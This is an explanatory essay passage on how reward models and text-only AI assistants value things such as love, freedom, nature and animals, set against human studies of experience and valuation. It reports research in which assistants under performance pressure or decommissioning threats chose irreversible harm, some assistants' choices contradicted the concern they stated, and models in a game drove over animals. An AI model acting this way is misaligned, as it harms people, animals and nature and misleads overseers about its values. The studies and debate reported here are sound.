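The plain log ratio can give very unlikely tokens high scores. A meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores log(1,000), or 6.9, well above the 1.39 for "Freedom", although either model would almost never produce it. The team therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In the example, "Freedom" would then score 0.25 × 1.39, or 0.35, and the meaningless token almost zero. To test the weighted score, they trained a copy of the small Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, the score ranked those ten words highest.

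Of the 85,517 tokens shared by the small Gemma assistant and the Llama assistant, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score for the change from Gemma to Llama. "Love" was second from last, above only a formatting mark. The team then compared three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models. In all 21 pairs, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was among the bottom two tokens. The gap tended to widen as the models grew, so there is no sign that larger models converge.

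The 21 comparisons are not fully independent, because they all involve one question and models from two companies. They also used the assistant versions, so they include whatever Google and Meta taught the models after pretraining. The evidence that the split began in pretraining comes mainly from the two small pretrained models. Christian and colleagues did not establish what in the companies' text or methods produced the split.

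### How much preference data it takes

The ten public reward models differ in size, data and method as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma assistants, using the same settings and preference data. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. As training went on, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "marriages" and "families" and fell for "accuracy".

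They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection. Changing the collection made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. Closing most of the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models took roughly 100,000 pairs, more than the Skywork collection contains.

The team also built a reward model on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and it leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others did not narrow over 106,000 pairs of training on the Skywork data.

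The gap was also striking in two reward models that Yang and colleagues trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method penalises changes that would damage the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve the base model's leanings. Because both the method and the amount of data differed, we cannot conclude from the comparison that more data stops helping. The public models that put "LOVE" and "freedom" first were both trained with this method, so the best-known example of the split may be unusually strong.

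Inherited leanings may last because preference data rarely contradicts them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout the later stages of training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers quickly changed the models' positions, but subsequent training on two popular sets of preference data changed them very little. In those sets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style.

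Bhatia and colleagues wrote new pairs of answers that took opposite positions. Training on these pairs with one method shifted the models' positions substantially. The method that uses a separate reward model barely changed them, probably because it penalizes straying from the starting model. These experiments measured chatbots' answers rather than reward scores, but reward models learn from the same kind of data, and they can learn little about love and freedom from pairs of answers that differ only in style.

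Research on politeness suggests the same. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They used the replies to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained eight versions, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. The starting model seemed to affect these weights more than the data or the method did, and the weights changed most in the first quarter of training.

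### A lean that the models share

All of these base models learned from text alone, so their lack of a body cannot explain why Llama-based models favor "freedom" more than Gemma-based ones do, or why the Qwen-based model leans further towards communion. It could still explain a lean they all share.

The public models share a lean towards words of love and feeling, but they were also asked the same question, which favours such words, and some share preference data. If the lean came from text itself, it should appear in every reward model with a text-only base. The team's Qwen-based model may be an exception. After training on the Skywork data, its five highest-scoring replies to the "greatest thing" question were "Create", "Learning", "help", "Creators" and a fragment of "merchantability", none of which is an emotion word. This is only one model and five tokens, and the model did rank communion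 words highly overall, but the result suggests that a reward model can learn from text alone without ranking emotion words first.

Some of the lean also seems to arise after pretraining. Christian and colleagues found that "Love" was the most probable first token in the largest Gemma 2 base model's answers to the same question, and that the top 20 also included "Pizza", "God" and "Chocolate". In the assistant version, "Love" still ranked first, but the other three had dropped out of the top 20, which now included "Hope", "Joy" and "Compassion". The base model had learned bodily answers such as "Pizza" from text alone, and Google's later training made them less likely. The two versions received the question in slightly different formats, which may account for part of the change.

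Audits of which features reward models favor suggest how later training could add warmth. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model before and after its developers trained it on 160,800 pairs of answers about helpfulness and harmlessness. The study used GPT-4 to label the answers for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the score. Before the training, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points less than an otherwise similar harmful one. Afterward, it scored 2.09 points more. The model also gave extra points for eloquence and positive sentiment.

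In 26% of pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. The raters in the OpenAI study disagreed with one another about as often, so this is less bad than it sounds. Revel and colleagues then had another language model reword about 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%, and among the features they tested, only changes in positivity had a clear effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to favoring the other answer rose by 13%. The effect is modest, but it comes from tone alone, and words such as "joy" and "hope" are inherently positive in tone.

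Other audits have found that reward models favor styles that have little to do with feelings. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists six tendencies of a reward model built on Mistral, another text-only base model, including favoring needless elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for superficial patterns in RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models. In one part of the test, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. A reward model could do well on such data by scoring answers on how they look.

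Reward models also favour some people's opinions over others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven older reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from surveys of Americans. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income and religion. The models varied in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the South with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

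Everyone in those surveys had a body, so embodiment cannot explain why the models matched some groups better than others. Having bodies also did not lead the groups to the same opinions. People also disagree about love and freedom, so even a reward model with the full experience of a human body would still match some people's values more closely than others'.

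## How language models treat nature and animals when asked in other ways

Reward models ranked the universe, gravity and breathing around 320th, but those ranks all come from one question, about the greatest thing ever. If text fails to convey what nature is worth, models should also value nature less than people do when researchers ask about it in other ways. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 asked in other ways, and three of them compared the models with people.

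Besides the rank of a word, researchers can measure whether a model agrees with statements about nature, and what it chooses when nature or animals compete with another goal. These measures can give different results in people as well as models. For example, a person may tell a pollster that forests are priceless but still choose a flight by price alone.

All five studies tested finished assistants, not reward models. An assistant's answers depend on its pretraining, the example answers it learned from, its training on preferences and the wording of the prompt. A reward model may have scored its drafts during training, but we can't infer from an assistant's favourable answers about nature that its reward model would rank nature highly. The studies are more useful for judging what models can learn from text. If an assistant trained on text alone treats nature much as people do, then text was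 enough for it to learn that behaviour. However, several of the assistants, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, had also learned from images.

### Agreement with statements about nature

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 assistants 17 statements from a German government survey that 2,552 adults had answered in 2024. Seven statements measure feelings, such as worry for future generations and outrage at plastic in the oceans. The other ten measure thinking, with items such as "We should not consume more resources than can regenerate". Each set forms a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean greener attitudes.

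Nineteen of the 31 assistants scored above the average German on both scales, four scored below on both, and eight had mixed results. The differences were modest, with 22 assistants within one standard deviation of the German average, a range that includes about 68% of Germans. Most of the assistants therefore resembled ordinary respondents with somewhat green views.

If lacking a body affects how models answer, the effect should be clearest on the scale of feeling. Only four large models (three versions of Claude, and GPT-4.1) combined high scores for thinking with rather low scores for feeling. But a German who agrees that deforestation outrages her is reporting a feeling, whereas the prompt told the models to evaluate each statement according to the best information available and reply with a number. A model could follow that instruction by judging whether outrage is warranted. Two of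 the scale's seven items also don't mention feelings, including one about whether climate change threatens life in Germany.

The survey also covers only forests, oceans and the climate, which campaigners have defended in print for decades. Campaigners don't defend gravity or breathing in this way, so a model could learn from text that rainforests are valuable without learning that breathing is. None of the five studies tested this, because none included questions about breathing, gravity or the universe.

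Kunkel and colleagues also asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost. Most models answered between 50 and 200 euros, well below the German environment agency's damage estimate of 300 euros. The models' prices for environmental harm correlated only weakly with their agreement scores. Kunkel and colleagues suspect that the models handle large numbers badly. Some models' answers about ecosystems changed by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for billions or trillions. The weak correlation could also mean that models readily agree with statements about protecting the environment even when they put a low price on harming it.

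### Low prejudice, but humans first

The gap between what models agree with and what they choose is clearest in research on speciesism, or discrimination based on species. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven assistants three tests that psychologists had already used on people.

The first was a questionnaire of six statements, such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and a higher average means more prejudice against animals. All seven assistants scored lower than the average American.

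In the second test, two boats are sinking and the respondent can save only one. One boat carries humans and the other carries dogs or pigs, in varying numbers, and respondents may also answer that they can't decide. Each dilemma has a weight of log2(2x), where x is the larger number of passengers. A dilemma with one human against one dog has a weight of 1, against two dogs 2, against ten dogs 4.32, and against a hundred dogs 7.64. A respondent who always saves the humans scores the sum of these weights, 14.97.

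| Test | Seven assistants | Adults | Children aged 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (1 to 7) | 1.84 to 3.30 | 3.64 | not tested |
| Humans over dogs (maximum 14.97) | 13.41 to 14.97 | 9.89 | 0.24 |
| Humans over pigs (maximum 14.97) | 14.31 to 14.97 | 12.30 | 4.58 |

The assistants thus expressed less prejudice than adults but favoured humans more strongly. These results are compatible, since somebody who campaigns for legal rights for chimpanzees may still save a stranger before a hundred pigs. The questionnaire covers how people may treat animals when nobody's life is at stake. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a kind statement, but they must give something up when choosing between the boats.

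Comparing averages may partly explain why the assistants appear to value animals less than people do. Suppose four adults in five always save the humans and the fifth has no preference and scores 0. The adults' average is then 11.97, close to their actual score for pigs. A model that had correctly learned the most common human answer and gave it every time would score 14.97. The spread of the scores fits this explanation. Jotautaitė and colleagues put each dilemma to each assistant 50 times, and four of the seven assistants saved the humans over the dogs every time, while the adults' answers varied widely.

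The third test suggests another reason. A human and a chimpanzee are dying, there is medicine for only one, and the description states each one's mental capacity. On a scale where 1 means definitely saving the human and 4 means no preference, people averaged 1.72 when both had high capacity and 2.08 when both had low capacity. All seven assistants answered exactly 4 in both cases. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five assistants favoured it, while people still favoured the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively infer that the assistants weigh mental capacity rather than species, which would also lead them to save humans before dogs. They add that the descriptions drew attention to capacity, and that an assistant might give weight to any trait a prompt emphasised.

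When the choice was between rescuing one dog and one pig, adults and children clearly favoured the dog, while the assistants were mostly undecided. Experience might explain this difference, since many people have lived with a dog and few with a pig. But the assistants had also learned to treat dogs as special, even though the rescue dilemma didn't show it. In a separate test with four models, Jotautaitė and colleagues supplied the beginnings of sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models objected in 95% of cases when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but continued the sentence without objecting in 59% of cases when it was a pig, cow or chicken.

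Children and adults both have bodies, but the children barely favoured humans over dogs while the adults favoured humans strongly, so having a body does not easily explain the preference. If the preference grows as children absorb their culture's norms, text could pass it on too, and a model trained on a very wide range of text might show an exaggerated form of the adult view.

### Choices with a price

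Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) studied lower-stakes choices in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*. They gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 American crowdworkers and to six assistants, which did each task 100 times. In one task, the user needs a return flight from New York to Los Angeles and lists four options. The cheapest costs $400 and emits 450 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the greenest costs more and emits 410 kilograms.

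People picked the greenest flight 28% of the time. Llama 3 and Claude picked it more often, about half the time. The two GPT models picked it at most 17% of the time, and Llama 2 and Gemini never did. All six assistants date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

For a trip from New York to Boston, every assistant recommended the train every time, compared with 60% of people. This could equally reflect concern for the climate or the usual advice for that route. As with the boats, the models seem to have turned a majority preference into a unanimous one.

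These results are weak evidence of whether the people or the assistants care about nature, partly because nobody was spending real money. When Arunasalam and colleagues repeated multiple-choice tasks with the options in a different order, the assistants' choices changed substantially, though no order reproduced the human pattern. People also disagreed with one another, so there is no single human valuation of 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a model to match. Across the 22 tasks with categories as answers, their agreement was only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

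Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, tested models on higher-stakes decisions at work. Each scenario includes at least one option that benefits everyone and one that does harm for a short-term gain. The analysis uses the 22 scenarios in which that harm is irreversible. The prompts come in six versions, from neutral to maximal pressure. Those in between introduce a performance target, make one metric the sole objective, threaten decommissioning or include an instruction to ignore side effects.

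The main model tested was Qwen3-30B, an assistant from Alibaba. As the pressure rose, it chose the irreversible harm in 0, 0, 2, 3, 14 and 17 of the 22 scenarios (77% at the highest level). Reasoning in writing before answering did not help. When it did so, it chose the harm in 18% of scenarios under the neutral prompt and 91% under maximal pressure, although about half of the answers with written reasoning ran out of space and needed a follow-up question with fixed options.

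Northen and Wang also tested 21 assistants from various companies. Their rates of harmful choices, averaged over the six levels, ranged from 0% to 93%. Eleven of the assistants gave usable ratings of their own concern for people, nature and AI systems. Five of these made choices that matched their ratings, while the other six made choices that did not reflect the concern they stated. Two Claude models never chose the harmful option, but other Claude models had helped to write the scenarios, which may have favoured them.

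Without a human comparison, nobody knows whether 77% is high. An employee might do as badly if their boss threatened to fire them and forbade them to consider side effects. Developers also train assistants to obey, so an assistant can make a harmful choice because it gives instructions a lot of weight rather than because it doesn't know what a wetland is worth. The scenarios also don't measure the value of nature alone, since the harm can fall on people or on the AI system's own future.

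*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the prompt with a tractor game in which nine assistants harvested corn across a pasture full of animals. When an animal blocks the way, the assistant can drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually uses two units of fuel from a supply of about 200 that never ran out in practice. The assistants almost always avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls.

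One version of the briefing said the score would include the driver's morality, but didn't define morality or mention animals. Six models reasoned before answering and had usable results for both versions. They drove over 0.4% to 39% of the animals they met under this briefing, and 85% to 100% when the briefing left morality out. Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as a living creature under the first briefing and as an obstacle under the second. How people would play the game is unknown, and many players run over animals in video games without wanting to harm real ones.

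### The value of nature or the approved opinion

A model could agree with pro-environmental statements because it has learned what nature is worth, or only because it has learned which opinions about nature people approve of. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because both would produce the same answers. But opinions learned from approval should depend more on the audience and the occasion, and the assistants' answers did vary with both.

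Kunkel and colleagues had three assistants answer again after the user had introduced themselves, for instance as a finance chief or an employee of an environmental charity. On a plane formed by the two 10-point scales, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved by an average of 1.93 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.74, although the user had not asked for a different opinion. In the tractor game, a single line about morality similarly made the difference between sparing most animals and killing most of them.

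Judgments about animals also follow custom closely. Jotautaitė and colleagues had a Claude model write remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as a boast about a pigskin jacket. After checking the remarks, they showed 1,003 of them to 17 assistants. On average, the assistants labelled 86% of the remarks as speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong. They called remarks about fur wrong 49% of the time and remarks about meat 28% of the time, which matches Western habits better than what the animals go through. There would be little reason for such a gap between mink and pigs if the models had derived the value of an animal's life independently of custom.

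This evidence supports the view that these assistants have mainly absorbed approved opinion much more than the idea that a body would have fixed the problem. People have bodies, and they too condemn fur more readily than bacon, tell pollsters what sounds good, and don't usually choose the greenest flight. Kunkel and colleagues remark that language models, as "disembodied entities", do not grasp the real meaning of their recommendations or face the consequences. Facing consequences might well make an agent more careful, but being careful is different from knowing what a forest is worth, and their survey did not test whether consequences have this effect.

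An assistant's answers may also understate what it learned from text. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that learned compassion for animals from additional text and were then trained further. On English questions about general moral reasoning, models trained on helpful answers scored 46.4%, while models trained on programming scored 71.9%. The difference vanished in a test that used several languages, so it may partly reflect wording. The result is still a reason not to attribute everything an assistant lacks to the text it learned from.

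Northen and Wang came closest to testing the effect of text alone. They continued training Qwen3-30B on 557 documents about outcomes that were good for people, nature and AI systems together, mixed with a larger amount of other text. The documents included 198 evaluations of World Bank projects that they had adapted into stories about decisions. The training used no images, sensor data or ratings of answers.

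After the lightest version of this training, the model chose irreversible harm under maximal pressure in 1 of the 22 scenarios, down from 17. When it could reason in writing first, it chose harm 32% of the time, compared with 91% before the training. It still went ahead in all 16 scenarios where going ahead was right, such as controlling crop pests, so the training had not simply made it overcautious. More intensive training on the same documents worked less well, leaving 7 harmful choices out of 22.

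The documents may have taught the model to recognise a type of exam question rather than to value living things, and the scenarios are private, so outsiders can't check how closely the documents resemble them. Each result also comes from a single run, and updating one software library moved the original model's average rate of harmful choices from 25% to 20%. But the drop from 17 to 1 is far larger than that. Before the training, the model's choices under pressure looked like those of a system that had never learned what such losses mean, and training on a few hundred documents changed most of them.

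## How people's valuations change when they experience a thing

The text-only explanation needs evidence that people value a thing differently after experiencing it, since otherwise a model trained on text would not lack anything that experience adds to human valuations. Psychologists and economists have found such differences with gambles, snacks and walks, though not always because experience gave people a better sense of what the thing was worth. They have also found, in a study that included speed dates, that a stranger's report can give people much of what they would learn from experience.

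### Reading the odds and trying the gamble

Suppose a student can take 3 points for certain or play a gamble that pays 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain option. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa three choices each from a set of six that included this one. The students earned two cents a point. Half of them read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and learned what each one paid by clicking it, as often as they liked, before choosing one to play for money. Each of the six choices was faced by 25 students from each group.

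Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who clicked. Across the six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Psychologists now call this difference the description–experience gap.

Clicking made students less willing to gamble in another choice, between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. The gamble was chosen by 48% of the readers but only 20% of the clickers. In both choices, the readers gave more weight to the rare outcome, which was winning nothing in the 4-point gamble and winning the prize in the 32-point gamble. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choices, describes this tendency to overweight rare outcomes. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, people choose as if a stated 80% chance of winning counted for only about 61%. The 4-point gamble then feels like 0.61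 × 4, or about 2.4 points, so 3 points for certain looks better.

Hertwig and colleagues give a medical example. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also seen many vaccinated children, probably none of whom had a seizure, so the parents may worry more than the doctor. The text reports the harm, and if anything its readers take the harm too seriously.

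If the same holds for everyday goods, experience could lower a valuation as easily as raise it. A person takes about 20,000 breaths a day, almost all of them without a struggle. Someone who judged breathing only from that experience would have little reason to value it highly, but someone who had read a book about drowning would have good reason to.

### How much of the gap comes from small samples

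The clickers made a median of 15 clicks per choice, or about seven per button, and a rare outcome often doesn't appear in so few clicks. In the choice with the 32-point prize, 18 of the 25 clickers never saw the prize, so as far as they could tell, they were choosing between 3 points and nothing. Of the six who saw the prize at least as often as the odds implied, four took the gamble.

By contrast, the 4-point gamble tends to look better than it is over a short run. A student who clicks it seven times has a 21% chance of seeing 4 points every time and a 37% chance of seeing a single zero, for an average of about 3.4 points. So about 58% of students should see a gamble that looks better than it is, and most of the others should see one that looks worse than 3 points for certain.

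Of the 25 clickers, 24 saw fewer zeros than the odds implied, as did all 25 in the matching choice with losses. This is unlikely to be luck, because anyone who clicks the gamble more than once has at most about a two in three chance of seeing too few zeros. Either the program's draws did not follow the stated odds or something went wrong in the count, so the 88% probably overstates how much trying a gamble changes people's minds.

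Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that short runs explain almost the whole gap. In the original data, prospect theory predicted only 27% of the clickers' choices from the true odds, which the clickers never saw. It predicted 69% from the outcomes each student had actually seen, compared with 63% of the readers' choices. On this account, the clickers weighed the odds much as the readers did but had seen different odds. In a new experiment with 46 students, Fox and Hadar also found that people remembered what they had seen very accurately. Their explanation is weakest for the 4-point gamble and the matching choice with losses, where the theory predicted only 56% and 52% of the clickers' choices, not much better than a coin toss.

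Later research supports a compromise. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the definition, far below the 36 points in the Haifa study. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain amount, and much smaller when both options were gambles. The largest cause of the gap was that people drew small samples before choosing. In 36% of the choices from experience, they had missed at least one possible outcome.

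But some gap remained even when people saw representative samples. Wulff and colleagues selected 3,681 choices in which the outcomes people saw came close to the true odds, and these still differed from the choices of people who had read the odds. The cause of the remaining gap is uncertain. People may give too much weight to the last few outcomes, but of 21 studies that tested this, ten found it, nine did not, and two found that early outcomes counted for more.

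The remaining cause, whatever it is, need not depend on having a body. The clickers and the readers both looked at numbers on a screen, and a point was worth two cents to everyone. In these studies, "experience" means learning from a series of outcomes instead of a summary, and text can record such a series.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 360 Americans and 20 language models choices between gambles, either with stated odds or with a written history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. When people read histories, they chose more like an imaginary agent who always takes the higher average payoff. So for people, too, changing the kind of text was enough to change their choices.

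The models' choices also changed after they read histories, dramatically in conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and mostly moderately in leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1. Histories brought the choices of all seven leading models closer to people's, but the resemblance stayed loose. The best correlation between one of these models and the human choices, over all conditions, was 0.42. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact figures may not hold for other gambles. Still, if a model misjudges something after reading a summary of it, a case-by-case record of what happened to people might correct the error without any new kind of input.

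### A snack within reach

Gambles are an odd test of what a thing is worth, because everybody already knows the value of money. Bushong, King and colleagues (2010) tested ordinary goods instead in *Pavlovian Processes in Consumer Choice*. Hungry participants saw various foods as written names, as sharp photographs, or on a tray in front of them, and then bid for the food with real money.

The bidding used a design that rewards honesty. A bidder names the most they would pay, and a random draw sets the price. If the price is no higher than the bid, the bidder buys at that price, and otherwise there is no sale. Someone who values a chocolate bar at $1 does best by bidding $1, because a bid of $1.50 could leave them paying $1.30 for it, and with a bid of 50 cents they could miss the chance to buy it for 80 cents.

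People bid about the same for a food whether they read its name or saw its photograph, but they bid about 50% more when the food itself was on the table. To test whether the smell was responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment with goods that have little or no smell. American Scientist's *Brains Like To Keep It Real* reports that people also bid about 50% more for key chains, pens and baseball caps when these were in front of them. Across the experiments, the increase ranged from 40% to 61%.

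In the most informative test, the researchers put a sheet of clear plexiglass between bidders and the goods. Bids fell back to the level seen when people were shown only names or photographs, according to Caltech, where the team worked. Bidders could still see the real object's size and colour, so if they had been paying more because they knew more about the item, most of the increase should have remained. The team's explanation is that an appealing item within reach prompts the body to take hold of it, and this readiness raises the bid. They compare this reflex to that of Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal for food.

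The higher bid is a real effect of having a body, which no written name can reproduce, but it's doubtful that it reflects a truer judgment. Shops put sweets beside the till because people buy things there that they wouldn't have put on a shopping list, and few of those shoppers would say they had learned what the sweets were really worth. A defender of the text-only explanation could answer that impulses are part of human valuation, so a stand-in for human preferences ought to include them. Even so, such impulses can't account for the crowd's ranking on EloEverything, because its visitors also judged names and pictures, in effect the conditions under which the Caltech participants bid less.

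The equal bids for names and photographs suggest that the pictures on the site may have made less difference to that crowd than one might suspect, at least for familiar things. But the bidders had been eating all their lives, so the word "chocolate" could remind them of a taste they already knew. Their bids don't show that a name would convey as much to a reader who had never eaten, and a text-only model has to learn the value of chocolate from other words.

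### A walk beside the canal

People can also misjudge an experience they have had many times. In *Underestimating Nearby Nature*, Nisbet and Zelenski (2011) ran two experiments on short walks and found that people were much happier after walking in nearby nature than after walking indoors. People who predicted their mood expected a smaller benefit from the outdoor walk than the walkers felt.

In one of the experiments, according to the British Psychological Society, half of the 150 students took a 17-minute walk, either beside a canal or through the tunnels of their campus in Ottawa. The other half stayed where they were and predicted how such a walk would make them feel. Tunnels are dreary, so almost any outdoor route could seem pleasant by comparison. Trammell, Harriger and Krumrei-Mancuso used fairer alternatives with 188 students and still found that a walk in nature improved mood more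 than a walk through a town or on a treadmill.

The evidence that people mispredict how natural places will make them feel is weaker than the evidence that those places make them feel better. Crawford (2020), in *Affective forecasting*, compared predicted and actual feelings about natural and urban places in three studies. One used virtual settings, one asked people to look back on time they had spent outdoors, and one used real walks. People felt better and calmer in natural places, but the studies did not conclusively show that people underestimate this effect or overestimate the pleasures of a city.

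If Nisbet and Zelenski are right, experiencing nature changes how people value it, as the text-only explanation requires. But the students who made the predictions had bodies and had presumably taken hundreds of walks, and they still underestimated the experience. Evidently, people can have an experience and later fail to recall its worth. Visitors to EloEverything were in the same position as those students. If they made the same mistake, their ranking puts nature lower than their own feelings outdoors would justify, and a reward model that matched the ranking perfectly would undervalue nature too.

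A pleasant walk may improve someone's mood without changing their considered view of nature's worth. Nisbet and Zelenski found that people's good mood outdoors went with a stronger sense of connection to nature, which other research links to concern for the environment. But according to *Undervurderte naturopplevingar* (2011), a notice in the Norwegian psychology journal Psykologtidsskriftet, they acknowledged that no research had shown that time outdoors changes people's relationship with nature in the long run.

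### What a stranger's report can pass on

If people predict their own enjoyment badly, someone who has already had the experience may be a better guide. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with five-minute speed dates. Before meeting a man, some women received information about him, and others learned only how another woman had felt about her date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, and afterward reported how much she had enjoyed it. The women who knew only the other woman's reaction predicted more accurately.

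A second experiment, on how students would feel after a peer evaluated them, gave the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports a 30 to 60 percent gain in accuracy. The samples were small (25 people in the dating comparison and 88 in the evaluation one), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Both kinds of information in the experiment were secondhand. A woman who read about the man had to imagine the date, and she could draw on her memory, her feelings and everything else that the text-only explanation says a model lacks. A woman who knew the other woman's reaction could expect to feel the same without imagining the date. The second method worked better, and a system without a body can also use it.

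The result also casts doubt on the intuition that nobody can judge an experience properly from the outside, an intuition that makes the text-only explanation attractive. Both the participants and independent judges wrongly thought that information about the event would help the participants more than another person's reaction would. According to Time, people held on to this belief even after learning how poor their own predictions had been.

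Philosophers dispute whether a person can ever learn from a report what an experience would be worth to them, but a reward model only has to predict which answer people will prefer, much as the women had to predict a rating. To help with that, its training text contains a huge number of other people's reactions, in reviews, diaries, letters and forum posts. Some were written by people just back from a walk, who describe the good mood that the students at the desk failed to predict.

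A model is still worse off than the women in one important way. Each woman had a report from someone much like herself about the man she was going to meet. Reports in training text come from all kinds of people, often with no sign of who they are, and hotel guests are more likely to write a review after a wonderful or dreadful stay than after an ordinary one. A model that treated these reviews as a fair sample would make the same type of mistake as the students who clicked a button seven times, except that its sample would contain too many rare events instead of too few.

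Text also covers experiences unevenly. People routinely write about films, meals and first dates, but hardly anyone writes about an ordinary breath. The useful reports about breathing come from people who have had to go without it for a while, such as asthma patients and divers. Those about gravity come from astronauts, who have to learn to walk again after months in orbit. These published accounts describe the contrast between having something and lacking it, which other people don't experience in daily life.

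## The octopus argument and the colour knowledge of people born blind

A diver's account of running out of air can teach readers the value of breathing only if they understand the account. The women in the speed-dating experiment had enjoyed conversations before, so they understood what another woman's rating meant. A text-only model has learned the word "enjoy" only from other words. Some philosophers and linguists argue that words learned in this way mean nothing to the learner. If they are right, a text-only model could not learn the value of air from divers' memoirs, however many it processed.

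### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry its best-known form in 1990. He asked readers to imagine trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to more unfamiliar characters. The learner might come to know exactly which strings of characters go together without ever finding out that one of them means "horse".

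Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a system's symbols could have their own meaning, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. He was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese uses a rule book to write replies that people outside take for fluent Chinese. The replies mean something to the people outside, but the person inside does not understand them.

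*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out Harnad's own solution. The senses give a person two kinds of non-symbolic representation. Iconic representations are something like sensory copies, and they let a person tell one animal from another. A categorical representation of horses keeps only the features they share, which lets a person recognise a horse. A basic set of words attaches to these representations, and combinations of those words can define the rest. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition.

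Even on Harnad's view, a learner who has a base of grounded words can learn most of a vocabulary through words alone. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words that define one another and examines how large that base has to be. Any difficulty a text-only model has would come from having no grounded base at all.

But the dictionary is a poor analogy for a model's training text, because it gives each word only a line or two of definition, while common words appear in training text in millions of sentences about what people did, wanted and regretted. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller therefore needed an argument that would hold no matter how much text the learner had.

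### The octopus between two islands

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands. They find telegraphs connected by an undersea cable and use them to send each other messages. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A types. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

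The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, but it remembers that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", and A accepts that reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus can't offer any useful advice. Bender and Koller remark that if the bear hadn't eaten A first, she would now discover the deception.

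The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its link to something outside language, namely what a speaker uses it to convey.
2. A language model's training data contain only the expressions, which Bender and Koller call form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the link.
4. A system without the link will eventually fail when somebody says something new that depends on the world.

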